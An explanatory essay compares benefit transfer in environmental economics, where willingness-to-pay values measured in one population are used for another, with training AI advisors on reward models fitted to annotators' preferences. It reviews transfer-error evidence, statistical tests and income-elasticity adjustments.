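# Using values measured in one population to align AI advisors for another

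## What benefit transfer is and how it resembles aligning an AI model

Benefit transfer is the practice of using a value estimated in one place or population as the estimate for another. Economists do this mostly for things without a market price, such as cleaner water or a lower risk of illness. For instance, a regulator in Poland may have to decide whether to pay for cleaning a lake that sewage and farm run-off have filled with algae. If nobody has asked nearby residents what a cleaner lake is worth to them, the regulator could use the answers that people in Norway gave researchers about Norwegian lakes with much the same problem.

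The developer of an AI advisor (a language model that recommends or makes choices for a user) is in a similar position, because the developer trains the advisor on some people's judgments and then offers it to users in nearly every country. Economists and AI developers also fit the same statistical model to people's choices. Whether the resemblance extends beyond the mathematics is an empirical question.

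The lake case comes from *Lake Water Quality Valuation*, in which Czajkowski, Markowska and colleagues repeated a 1997 Norwegian survey at Łęgowskie Lake in Poland in the autumn of 2005 to test how closely the Norwegian values matched Polish ones. Households at two Norwegian sites were willing to pay the equivalent of $108 and $142 to improve their lake by one class on a five-class scale, while the Polish households were willing to pay about $7. A regulator who had copied the Norwegian number at market exchange rates would have overvalued the clean-up by a factor of roughly fifteen to nineteen. The case is extreme. Ready, Navrud and colleagues, in *Benefit transfer in Europe*, found an average error of 38% when they transferred health values between five European countries.

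### Willingness to pay

Economists usually measure the values they transfer from one place to another as willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get something. Willingness to pay depends on what people can afford as well as what they want, so a low figure does not by itself show that someone cares little.

One way to find the local value is to ask people. At Łęgowskie Lake, interviewers first explained the pollution, using maps and a chart showing what each of five quality classes means for fish, algae, swimming and drinking water. They then asked how much more the household would pay in sewage charges to improve the lake by one class or by two. People chose an amount from a card, and the researchers assumed the true figure lay between the highest amount a person accepted and the next one up. About 22% said that clean water mattered to them but that somebody else should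 pay for it. Economists call this a protest answer, and the researchers excluded these responses. Among the rest, two thirds named the same sum for two classes of improvement as for one, which suggests that many were expressing support for a cleaner lake more than pricing a particular amount of cleaning. So the local value, against which any transfer is judged, is itself rather uncertain.

The other way is to watch what people do when their own money is at stake. In *The Economics of Urban Transportation*, Small and Verhoef (2007) treat travellers' willingness to pay for shorter journeys alongside models of how people choose their route, means of transport and departure time. A driver who pays a $3 toll to save fifteen minutes values an hour at $12 or more, and one who stays on the free road values it at $12 or less. A single choice gives only a bound, but economists can estimate the value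 itself from many choices at different tolls and time savings. The drawback is that nobody buys some goods, such as a lower phosphorus level in a lake, and economists fall back on surveys to value those.

### Two ways of carrying a value across

The study population is the group whose values researchers measured, and the target population is the group to which those values are then applied. In the lake case, the study population is Norwegian and the target population is Polish. The transfer error is the percentage by which the transferred value differs from the value measured directly in the target population.

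Unit value transfer carries over a single figure, usually an average, from the study population to the target population. In its simplest form, it rests on the strong assumption, spelled out in the Danish guidelines *Practical tools for value transfer in Denmark*, that the average person in both populations gets the same well-being from the good. Analysts often adjust this figure for exchange rates, price levels or income.

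Function transfer carries over an equation that predicts value from people's characteristics, and the analyst fills in the characteristics of the target population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Norwegian survey yields this:

Willingness to pay = $10 + 0.02 × monthly household income + $25 if the household uses the lake

If Norwegian households earn $3,000 on average and 80% of them use the lake, the equation gives a mean of $90. With unit value transfer, an analyst would use that $90 for Poland unchanged. With function transfer, the analyst would put Polish figures into the equation, say an income of $1,000 and a 30% share of users, and get $37.50.

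The weak point of function transfer is that it also transfers the coefficients. The 0.02 and the $25 describe how Norwegians respond to income and to using a lake, and the analyst has to assume that Poles respond in the same way. The 1997 Norwegian study included an equation designed for transfer, whose variables included age, household income, education and use of the lake. When Czajkowski and colleagues fitted an equation of that form to their own data, household income was the only reliable predictor for the Polish sample, and they judged the function unusable. The places also differed in ways the equation did not include. More than ten alternative lakes lay within ten kilometres of Łęgowskie Lake, while the Norwegian sites had no similar substitutes nearby.

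Despite these problems, researchers don't always run a new survey, usually because of the cost and time. The Polish study needed a pilot and a team of interviewers who called at every house in the lakeside village, and it produced 202 usable interviews about one lake. Poland has about 9,000 lakes larger than a hectare. Measuring values afresh in the target population, called local elicitation, is the better method when somebody will pay for it, but usually nobody will. A developer with users in nearly every country faces the same limits of cost and time.

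### The model of choice that economists use

Economists who study choices begin with utility, a number for how attractive an option is to a person. They split it into a part V, which depends on things they can observe such as quality and price, and a random part that stands for everything else. If the random part follows a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the chance that someone picks option A over option B is

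P(A) = exp[V(A)] / (exp[V(A)] + exp[V(B)])

This is the logit model. With two options, the chance of choosing A is one half when V(A) equals V(B), and it approaches one as V(A) rises further above V(B). Each additional option adds a term to the denominator.

In most applied work V is a weighted sum:

V = b × quality + c × price

Here b is positive, because people like quality, and c is negative, because they dislike paying. Willingness to pay for one more unit of quality is the price rise w that exactly cancels the gain, leaving V where it was. That means b + c × w = 0, and therefore

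w = −b / c

If b is 0.8 for each class of water quality and c is −0.02 for each dollar, willingness to pay for one class is 0.8 / 0.02, or $40. At that price, half of people accept the improvement and half keep the lake as it is. At $20 the difference in V is 0.4 and about 60% accept; at $100 it is −1.2 and about 23% accept. Doubling both coefficients makes choices more predictable, with 69% accepting at $20, but willingness to pay is still $40. The size of the coefficients depends on how noisy people's choices are, but this effect cancels when one is divided by the other, which gives a value in dollars.

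Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, describe this ratio as standard practice and show where it fails. If the data cannot rule out a price coefficient near zero, the ratio can be almost anything, and someone who hardly reacts to price can appear willing to pay a huge amount. They simulated two coefficients that were each just significant at the usual 5% level. The ratio's standard deviation was about 24 across 1,000 draws and 12,770 across 100 million draws, while the median was 0.97 both times.

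Researchers can apply the same method to an AI advisor. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told language models to book hotel rooms for a user and gave them 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price, view, floor, club access and a few other features. They then fitted a logit model to each language model's choices. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the coefficient was 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price, both on standardised scales. Converted back into money, these coefficients value club access at HK$849 a night, compared with HK$437 in an earlier study of human guests in Hong Kong. Some smaller models had a positive price coefficient, which would mean that the user preferred to pay more, and the researchers dropped those models from the analysis. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) had language models vote on a tax for cleaner water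 and encountered the problem that Carson and Czajkowski describe. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no significant response to price in any of nine versions of the question, so its votes can't be used to estimate willingness to pay.

### The same model inside a reward model

Developers train language models partly on preference data, which are records of which answer people preferred out of two or more. In the usual procedure, paid annotators compare answers to the same prompt. The developer fits a reward model to their choices, which scores any answer by predicting how much people would like it. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for changing the model too much.

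As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard reward model derives from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[r(B) − r(A)])

Dividing the top and bottom of the logit formula above by exp[V(A)] gives this formula, with r in place of V, so the two models are identical when there are two options. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives the Bradley–Terry formula as economists do, from utility plus Gumbel noise. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the reward model a binary logit and traces direct preference optimisation, a newer training method that skips the separate reward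 model but keeps the formula, back to the economist Daniel McFadden's work on choice in the 1970s. An econometrician estimating a logit and a developer training a reward model also fit their models the same way, by looking for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

In the lake example, V has two coefficients, which anyone can read off and divide. A reward model is a neural network that takes the whole prompt and answer as input, and it has no single coefficient for quality or price.

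### No price, no common unit

The larger difference is that economists' data come from choices between options with prices, where people give something up when they choose. Annotators usually pay nothing whichever answer they pick. Even if the answers mention prices, such as those of two hotels, the annotators aren't spending their own money. Preference data therefore lack the c that turns b into dollars.

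*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry scores have meaning only up to an added constant, so adding ten to all of them changes no predicted choice. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. Rawat demonstrates this with a toy problem about when to replace an engine. The rewards he recovered from preferences were 0.76 too low when mileage was low and 0.10 too high when it was high, yet the predicted preferences were all correct.

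Differences between scores carry information, but they are measured relative to the noise in people's judgments. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two pairs of answers, one where the worse answer has an obvious spelling mistake and one where it gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both pairs. If 99% do so in each, the Bradley–Terry gap is about 4.6 in both, and the spelling mistake counts as much as the dangerous advice. They also prove that no training method that relies only on such comparisons can always find the model people like best, because the comparisons don't show how large a loss on one prompt people would accept for a gain on another. The same reasoning suggests a problem for transfer, since annotators in one country who answer more consistently than those in another will have larger score gaps even if both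 groups care equally.

Their remedy, borrowed from economics, was to have five annotators state their willingness to pay for the better answer in over 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. The test favours the first model, which was trained on the kind of answer it had to predict, but it does show that ordinary scores are a poor substitute for strength of preference.

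The remedy only partly helps anyone hoping to transfer values between populations. No money changed hands, and Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's amounts by that annotator's own standard deviation before pooling them, so a dollar from one person no longer counts the same as a dollar from another. This is reasonable for their purpose of serving a single developer's preferences, but it also erases the differences in spending power that benefit transfer has to account for.

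### The correspondence

| Benefit transfer | Training an AI advisor |
|---|---|
| Study population: the surveyed Norwegian households | The annotators who compared answers |
| Target population: households near the Polish lake | The advisor's users |
| The transferred function: an equation for willingness to pay | The reward model |
| Characteristics filled in, such as income and use of the lake | Whatever the prompt reveals about the user |
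| Transfer error: the gap from the value measured in Poland | The gap between the model's scores and the users' own preferences |
| Local elicitation: a new survey in Poland | Preference data collected from the users themselves |

This analogy needs testing. The shared formula does not guarantee that adjustments which help with lakes will help with language models, or that errors will be of similar size. There is some sign of the same kind of problem in AI models. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) report in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* that a reward model trained on broad data matched the preferences of people in seven countries only about 59% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

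The analogy is weakest in the fourth row. A transferred equation includes variables for the target population's characteristics. A standard reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and it gives that answer the same score for every user unless the prompt mentions the user's income or country. In practice this looks more like unit value transfer, because it applies one pooled set of preferences to all users. Rawat points out that labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors build in some rule for whose preferences count, whether or not the developer chose one, so the pooled preferences are not a neutral average.

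The last step of training, in which a developer optimises a language model against a reward model, has no counterpart in economics. If a regulator borrows a figure that is too high, the mistake affects the valuation of one lake. The developer, however, is searching for answers that score highly, and some do so because the reward model is wrong about them. An error that would be tolerable in a transferred value could therefore grow during training. The penalty for straying from the original model is meant to limit this.

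### Advising one person and advising a government

How much a transfer error matters depends on whom the advisor serves. The hotel assistant of Reusens and colleagues acts for one person who is spending their own money. An advisor that decides whether a traveller should accept payment for a longer wait would do the same. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) covers this kind of trade-off, and some models in it priced an hour at anywhere from under $1 to $25, depending on the country. Even a perfect national average is only a first guess at what such a user values. At Łęgowskie Lake, for example, the mean was 24 złoty, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 250.

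Unlike a regulator, an advisor serving one person can ask the user about their preferences or look at their past choices. But it can overreact to what it learns. When Reusens and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro three past bookings in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the implied value of club access rose tenfold.

A government needs the average itself. It multiplies mean willingness to pay by the number of households and compares the total with the cost, so individual differences average out, but any bias in the mean affects the decision. Suppose 10,000 households live around the Polish lake and cleaning it costs $500,000. After adjustment for price levels, the Polish survey gives about $13 a household, or $133,000 in all, and the project fails. The higher of the two Norwegian figures gives $96 a household, or $964,000, and the project passes. A ministry that used a language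 model's answers in place of a survey would run the same risk. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Claude Sonnet 5's votes implied that a household with an income of $75,000 would pay $1,155 a year for a one-level improvement in local water, while the human mean was $316.

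## How transfer error is measured and how large it is

A regulator who borrows a value because no local survey exists has no local value to check it against. Economists therefore study transfer error in cases where researchers have measured the value in both populations. There are now dozens of these cases, including the Norwegian and Polish lakes.

### The convergent validity test

Economists call the standard check a convergent validity test. Researchers measure the value of the same kind of good in two populations, often with the same questionnaire. They predict one measurement from the other, either by copying the average or by filling in an equation, and then compare the prediction with the actual measurement. A developer could run the same test on an AI advisor by collecting preference data in two countries, training a reward model on data from the first and scoring it against data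 from the second.

Researchers can compare the two values with a statistical test of whether they are the same, or with a percentage error that measures how far apart they are. Boyle, Kuminoff and colleagues (2010), in *The Benefit-Transfer Challenges*, reviewed four of the most cited studies and found that the result depends on the kind of test. For example, Kirchhoff, Colby and LaFrance studied recreation sites in Arizona and New Mexico and found that the equations used to predict value differed significantly between sites, but the values themselves did not.

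Another of the four is closer to the situation of an AI developer, who offers much the same product to different people. Morrison and colleagues valued wetlands in Australia. They transferred values between populations for the same wetland, and between wetlands for the same population. The transfers between wetlands were more accurate.

In one respect, these tests probably make benefit transfer look more accurate than it is in practice. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance to Enhance the Validity and Credibility of Environmental Benefit Transfers*, point out that the same team often designs both surveys together, with identical features. In a real transfer, the analyst has to use an older survey that someone else designed. If the two surveys share a bias, the values can also agree while both are wrong. An AI developer could have the same problem. If annotators in both countries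 favour longer answers whatever the content, a reward model that has learned to favour length will score well in both.

### The error formula and its direction

The usual measure of transfer error is

Transfer error = |transferred value − measured value| / measured value × 100%

where the measured value is the one from the target population. Suppose that surveys put the value of a cleaner beach at $10 a household in one town and $20 in another. An analyst who uses the first town's $10 for the second is $10 out on a value of $20, an error of 50%. An analyst who uses the second town's $20 for the first is $10 out on a value of $10, an error of 100%. The gap is ten dollars both times, and only the denominator has changed.

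When values are positive, the percentage error of an underestimate cannot exceed 100%, but that of an overestimate has no upper limit. In the lake case, copying the higher Norwegian figure to Poland gives an error of roughly 1,800%, while copying the Polish figure to Norway gives about 95%. Anyone who pools errors from many studies has to decide how to handle the two directions. Kaul and colleagues, whose review is the best known, left out reversed calculations.

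The asymmetry matters for developers because willingness to pay depends partly on what people can afford. Transferring values from a rich population to a poor one will therefore tend to produce larger percentage errors than transferring them the other way, even if the ratio between the two values is the same. Developers can compare the two directions fairly by reporting the ratio instead. Both beach transfers, for example, are wrong by a factor of two.

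The formula also ignores whether a transfer is too high or too low. If one transfer is 40% too high and another is 40% too low, their average error is 40%, the same as if both were 40% too high. The difference matters to a government adding up benefits over many lakes, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

### What the tests have found

In *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013) pooled 1,071 transfer errors from 31 studies and found a median of 39%. According to their conference slides for the same project, they had found 40 studies from 1990 to 2009 and excluded nine for reasons such as missing data and lack of peer review. The slides also give a mean error of 172% and a maximum of 7,496%. After the researchers removed 146 outliers, the median fell to 33% and the mean to 42%.

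Two years later, Randall Rosenberger updated the count in *Benefit Transfer Validity and Reliability* (2015), which covered 38 studies and separated value transfers from function transfers.

| Set of errors | Number | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues, all errors | 1,071 | 39% | 172% | 7,496% |
| Kaul and colleagues, without outliers | 925 | 33% | 42% | 172% |
| Rosenberger, value transfers | 1,792 | 45% | 140% | 7,496% |
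| Rosenberger, function transfers | 756 | 36% | 65% | 929% |

The two reviews overlap, as their identical maximum suggests, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Still, a typical error of 35 to 45% appears repeatedly. Boyle and colleagues found about 35% from a handful of studies, and Ready and colleagues found 38% for health values in Europe.

Kaul and colleagues found that transferring an equation (function transfer) produced less error than transferring a single value (value transfer), that combining several source studies tended to reduce error, and that geographical similarity was important for value transfers. Values from contingent valuation, in which interviewers ask people what they would pay for a described change, as at Łęgowskie Lake, also transferred with less error than values from other methods. In the regression in their slides, which leaves out the outliers,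 value transfer added roughly 11 percentage points to the error compared with function transfer. Using several source studies reduced the error by about 13 points, and geographical similarity reduced it by about 11.

The largest of these effects was that errors were about 25 points higher for changes in quality, such as cleaner water, than for changes in quantity. One likely reason is that quantities have standard units, such as hectares of wetland, while researchers have to invent units for quality and do so differently from study to study. For example, the meaning of "one class cleaner" depends on which chart the interviewer uses. If that is the explanation, values for minutes of waiting should transfer between an advisor's users more safely than values for a better view or a more comfortable seat.

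Function transfers have a less consistent advantage than the table suggests. They do better across the literature as a whole and in most studies that tried both methods, but Johnston and colleagues note that simple value transfers between countries have often done better when the countries are similar and the analyst corrects for income.

The pooled figures may also overstate the error in careful transfers. Rosenberger observes that researchers compare some pairs of estimates simply because they have them, including pairs that no analyst would use for a real decision. He cites a study of forests by Lindhjem and Navrud, in which the median error fell from 93% to 12% when they estimated the value for a new site from the single most suitable earlier estimate instead of the average of the whole literature. The mean error with the single estimate was still 71%, so choosing well helped in most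 cases but left large errors in a few.

### Why the mean is so far above the median

In Kaul and colleagues' data, the mean error is more than four times the median, partly because each error is calculated as a percentage of the value measured in the target population. If a survey there finds that people would pay $0.50 for something and the transferred value is $38, the error is 7,500%, about the size of the largest in either review. The same $37.50 gap on a good worth $100 would be an error of 37.5%. Very large errors therefore tend to come from target populations where the measured value was close to zero.

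A few studies also supply most of the extremes. The 7,496% error comes from Colombo and Hanley's 2008 study of farmland, which contributes 288 of the 1,792 value transfer errors in Rosenberger's table. Those 288 errors have a mean of 446% and make up about half of the sum of all the value transfer errors. Without them, the mean for value transfers would fall from 140% to about 81%. The medians also depend on a few studies, though less heavily. Nearly a third of the value transfer errors come from one study of saltwater fishing in Texas.

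Removing outliers, as Kaul and colleagues did, makes the mean more stable, but the 146 errors they removed must be almost entirely overestimates, because the largest error left was 172% and a positive value can't be underestimated by more than 100%. The removed errors make up 14% of the data, so about one transfer in seven produced a value more than 2.7 times the one researchers measured directly.

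For a developer serving many countries, the median is the right guide to the error in a typical one. If the pattern in these studies held, half of the countries would have an error above 39%. But the median would be the same whether the errors in the worst-served countries were 60% or 6,000%, and those are the countries where the advice would fail people. The mean reflects those errors, but it is affected most by a few values near zero, where a huge percentage error may be only a few dollars. It would be more useful to know what share of countries have errors above some limit, and in which direction. On that measure, the one-in-seven figure is more worrying than either average. It may be too low, because many of the tests compare places within one country, and Boyle and colleagues report that such transfers tend to be more accurate.

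The same formula can be applied to language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's value for club access in the hotel experiment was 94% above the figure for human guests, and the value of cleaner water implied by Claude Sonnet 5's votes was 265% above the human mean. Neither value was copied from a known study population, so these are not strictly transfer errors. But an economist would probably have excluded the 265% figure as an outlier if it had appeared in a set of lake studies.

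### Three sources of error

Rosenberger and Stanley (2006), in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*, divide the causes of transfer error into the three in their title.

The study population's value contains measurement error before anyone transfers it. Some of the error is chance, because a survey reaches only some of the people. The rest comes from the researchers' many judgments. The team at Łęgowskie Lake, for example, had to decide which amounts to print on the payment card and whether to drop the protest answers. Another team might have decided differently and reported a different value for the same lake.

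Generalization error arises when an analyst applies a value to people or places that the original researchers did not study. It is larger when the two populations, or the two goods, are less alike. Most people who worry about using Norwegian values in Poland have this error in mind, and it is the only one of the three that a better method of adjustment can reduce directly.

Publication error comes from how studies are selected for publication. Journals favor new methods and clear results, while an analyst looking for a value to transfer can use a competent routine survey. Johnston and colleagues add that researchers are less likely to submit weak or insignificant findings, and journals are less likely to publish them. This selection can distort the average of published estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true value of an improvement is $10 and each survey has a standard error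 of $8. Only estimates above about $16 will be statistically significant. If journals publish only those, every published estimate will be more than 50% too high, even if each survey was done carefully.

All three kinds of error probably have counterparts in training an AI advisor. Measurement error comes from annotators' inconsistency and from the choices someone made in writing their instructions. Generalization error comes from differences between the annotators and the users. A developer who relies on public preference datasets inherits other people's decisions about which languages, topics and annotators were worth paying for, which resembles publication error.

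Rosenberger and Stanley propose remedies mainly for the first and third errors. They recommend standard methods for the original surveys, closer adherence to transfer protocols, and an electronic journal for publishing value estimates with full documentation. The three errors are hard to separate afterward because they can offset each other. Johnston and colleagues explain that a transfer can look accurate when a study value that is too high is combined with an adjustment that is too low.

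### The benchmark is also an estimate

The value measured in the target population, which the formula treats as true, is also a survey estimate with measurement error. Johnston and colleagues stress that nobody ever observes willingness to pay for goods like these. Some of the recorded transfer error therefore comes from error in the target population's estimate.

The size of this effect depends on how precise the two surveys are. Rosenberger and Stanley, as quoted by Rosenberger, reason that even a flawless transfer would miss by roughly the square root of the sum of the two estimation variances. In a Dutch study of wildlife on peat meadows by Brouwer and Spaninks, one sample gave a mean willingness to pay of 54.5 (standard error 11.3) and the other gave 74.2 (standard error 5.8). The square root of 11.3² + 5.8² is about 12.7. Even if the two groups had held exactly the same value, surveys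 this precise would have differed by about 10 on average, an error of about 14% under the formula. The actual gap was 19.7, or 27%, so a good part of it could be noise.

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and unlike random noise, it does not shrink as surveys grow. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 28 studies in which researchers had asked for hypothetical and real payments by the same method. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and the mean was 2.60. A later review of 87 studies, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, concluded that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

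In their slides, Kaul and colleagues compare these figures with their own. Survey values differ from real payments by a median of 35% and a mean of 160%, and transferred values differ from survey values by a median of 39% and a mean of 172%. (They give 240% as the largest survey error, but this must be a mistake, since the highest ratio that Murphy and colleagues report is 25.08, an error of about 2,400%.) By this comparison, transferring a value introduces about as much error as the survey method itself.

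The comparison of sizes is fair, but transfer error is separate from survey error and can compound it. Hypothetical bias mostly pushes values in one direction. If it inflates both surveys equally, the percentage gap between them stays the same and the convergent validity test does not detect it. Boyle and colleagues give the example of a survey that overstates the true value by 35%, followed by a transfer with a further error of 35%. If the errors are simply added, they cancel when the second is downward and total 70% when it is upward. Strictly, they multiply, so the final value is 12% too low or 82% too high. Either way, a measured error of 35% is compatible with a real one that is much smaller or much larger.

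Estimates are more accurate where a real price eventually appears. Boyle and colleagues cite research on American commercial property, where appraisers who predicted a building's price from sales of similar buildings nearby were off by 11% on average. An appraiser learns the actual price when the building is sold, but an economist who transfers the value of a lake has no sale price to check against. An advisor that books hotels or flights is closer to the appraiser's case, because its developer could compare the values it assumes with what users buy. There are no such purchases for pollution or public safety, so the best available benchmark is a local survey.

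### Testing whether the error is small enough

Because both values are uncertain, researchers want to know whether a gap between them is real. Many have used a t-test, which assumes the two values are equal, and have called the transfer valid unless the data gave strong enough evidence of a difference. Small, noisy surveys rarely provide that evidence, so a transfer is more likely to pass the test when the surveys are worse.

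Kristofersson and Navrud (2005), in *Validity Tests of Benefit Transfer*, proposed reversing the burden of proof. They argue that theory gives no reason to expect equal values in the first place, since willingness to pay depends on income, prices, the available substitutes and the state of the environment before the change. They recommend the equivalence test, which drug researchers use to decide whether two medicines have the same effect. The researcher first sets a tolerance, the largest difference that would not matter for the decision. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least that large. To reject it at the 5% level, the researcher has to show that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the tolerance. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each, one for each direction.)

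In their example, the measured value is $100 a household, the transferred value is $110 and the tolerance is 20%, or $20. The results depend on the standard error of the difference:

| Standard error | t-test | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Values differ, transfer fails | $3 to $17 | Transfer passes |
| $8 | No significant difference, transfer passes | −$3 to $23 | Transfer fails |

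The transfer error is 10% in both rows. The transfer fails the t-test when the surveys are good and passes it when they are poor. The equivalence test sensibly gives the opposite result.

Kristofersson and Navrud then reanalysed the Dutch meadow data. Brouwer and Spaninks had found no significant difference between 54.5 and 74.2 and concluded that the transfer was statistically valid, despite the 27% error. The transfer fails an equivalence test even with a tolerance of 50%, mainly because one sample had only 56 people. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If a few dozen annotators in a new country don't differ significantly from the existing ones, there may only have been too few of them to detect a difference.

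Kristofersson and Navrud took the 20% tolerance from drug testing, and they say that economists would have to agree on their own limits for different uses. The standard is demanding for benefit transfer because a transfer with a measured error above 20% fails however large the surveys are, and more than half of the errors in Kaul and colleagues' data were above 20%. The estimates must also be precise. Even if the two estimates were identical, the standard error of the difference would have to be below about 12% of the value. In the Dutch study it was 17%, so those surveys could not have shown that the transfer was accurate to within 20%, even if their averages had matched.

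## Adjusting for income

People with less money can pay less, so a value measured in a rich population usually overstates what people in a poorer one would pay. Analysts adjust for income more often than for any other difference between populations. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, report that guidance on valuing the risk of death generally supports adjusting only for income, on the grounds that the evidence on other differences is too weak.

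The usual correction is

Target value = study value × (target income / study income)^elasticity

The exponent is the income elasticity of willingness to pay, the percentage by which willingness to pay changes when income changes by one percent. Suppose the study population would pay $100 for something and the target population earns half as much. An elasticity of 0 leaves the value at $100. An elasticity of 1 gives $50, which is the same share of income in both populations. An elasticity of 0.5 gives $71, a larger share of income for the poorer population, and 1.5 gives $35, a smaller share.

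The analyst can look up both incomes, but the elasticity is much harder to find. The formula also assumes that the elasticity is the same at every income between the two.

### From the United States to Burundi

Economists often apply the formula to the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) gives the example of someone who would pay $600 to lower this year's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Dividing $600 by 1/10,000 gives $6 million. This is the total that 10,000 such people would pay for a measure expected to prevent one death among them, not the amount any one person would pay to escape certain death.

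Many estimates come from wages. Researchers compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs, allowing for education, experience and so on, and treat the extra pay as the price of the extra risk. Few countries keep good enough records of workplace deaths for this, and surveys are scarce too. Robinson and colleagues found only 26 studies in the 172 countries that had counted as low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years.

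*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) therefore proposed that other countries start from the American value and scale it by income. It calculated values for 189 countries, using a US value of $9.6 million, a US income of $55,980 per person and an elasticity of 1.0. The results ranged from $45,000 in Burundi, where income was $260 per person, to $18.3 million in Bermuda, where it was $106,140.

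The table below shows the same calculation for five countries, using the incomes in their paper and two other elasticities within the range economists have estimated.

| Country | Income per person | Elasticity 0.6 | Elasticity 1.0 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | $260 | $384,000 | $45,000 | $3,000 |
| India | $1,600 | $1.1 million | $275,000 | $47,000 |
| Poland | $13,340 | $4.1 million | $2.3 million | $1.1 million |
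| United Kingdom | $43,390 | $8.3 million | $7.5 million | $6.6 million |
| Bermuda | $106,140 | $14.1 million | $18.3 million | $25.1 million |

Going from 0.6 to 1.5 lowers the British value by about a fifth and divides the Burundian value by 126.

An AI advisor could give opposite advice depending on this number. Suppose a user in Burundi with an average income asks whether to buy a motorcycle helmet for $10, and that the helmet lowers the user's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. With an elasticity of 0.6, the helmet is worth up to $38 to this user, or 15% of a year's income, and the advisor would recommend it. With 1.0 it is worth about $4.50, and with 1.5 about 30 cents, so the advisor would recommend against it. (Whether a developer should let a low income count against safety at all is a moral question, which the formula doesn't settle.)

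### What a wrong elasticity costs

If two analysts use the same study value and incomes but different elasticities, dividing one answer by the other cancels the study value. What remains is

Ratio of the two answers = (richer income / poorer income)^(difference in elasticity)

The cost of a wrong elasticity therefore depends on how far apart the two incomes are.

| Income gap | Error in the answer if the elasticity is wrong by 0.1 | Error in the answer if the elasticity is wrong by 0.5 |
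|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | factor of 1.04 | factor of 1.2 |
| 2-fold | factor of 1.07 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10-fold | factor of 1.3 | factor of 3.2 |
| 50-fold | factor of 1.5 | factor of 7.1 |
| 215-fold (US to Burundi) | factor of 1.7 | factor of 14.7 |

An error of 0.5 in the elasticity changes the adjusted value about sevenfold when incomes differ 50-fold, but only by about a fifth when they differ 1.5-fold. When incomes differ twofold, the same error can make the value 41% too high, about the median transfer error that Kaul and colleagues found from all causes together. Between countries with similar incomes, the choice of elasticity hardly matters, and there may be little to gain from adjusting. Ready and colleagues adjusted their transfers between five European countries for income, health and other measurable differences, and the transfers did not improve.

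When incomes differ widely, even ordinary statistical uncertainty can make the adjusted value nearly useless. Viscusi and Masterman's 95% confidence interval for the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life outside the United States runs from 0.81 to 1.39. For Burundi, the low end gives a value of about $121,000 and the high end about $5,500.

An error in the study value is less serious, because it changes the result by the same proportion whatever the income gap. Robinson and colleagues compare several official values with income per person. The US Department of Transportation's value is 166 times income, while that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is 98 times. With an elasticity of 1.0, an analyst who starts from the OECD's multiple gets a value about 40% lower in every country than one who starts from the US multiple.

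### Where the elasticities come from

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives a straight line whose slope is the elasticity. Viscusi and Masterman gathered 953 estimates of the value of a statistical life from 68 wage studies and regressed the logarithm of each estimate on the logarithm of the workers' average income. They estimated the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.0 elsewhere.

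In the raw data, the average published value was higher outside the United States ($15.6 million) than inside it ($13.0 million), although workers elsewhere earned less. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to publication bias, and in particular to researchers who use American results to judge which answers are plausible. To correct for it, they added each estimate's standard error to the regression, since imprecise estimates that get published tend to be high. The correction lowered the American elasticity from 0.72 to 0.52 and barely changed the non-American one.

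Viscusi and Masterman's income elasticity of 1.0 is a weaker basis for valuing risk in Burundi than the size of their dataset suggests. They class all but two of the thirteen countries outside the United States as rich. The exceptions are India and Pakistan, and Pakistan's income of $1,440 was still more than five times Burundi's. They also gave each article its own intercept in the regression, which removes differences in method between research teams but also any comparison between a poor country in one article and a rich country in another. The slope therefore comes from income differences among the estimates within an article, but the formula applies it between countries.

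This matters because elasticities differ a lot depending on whom researchers compare. In Hammitt and Robinson's review, surveys that compare richer and poorer respondents within rich countries tend to give low elasticities, while studies that follow one country as it grows richer, or that compare two countries, give much higher ones. In Taiwan, for example, income per person grew about 2.5-fold between 1982 and 1997, and the value of a statistical life grew fast enough to imply an elasticity of 2 to 3.

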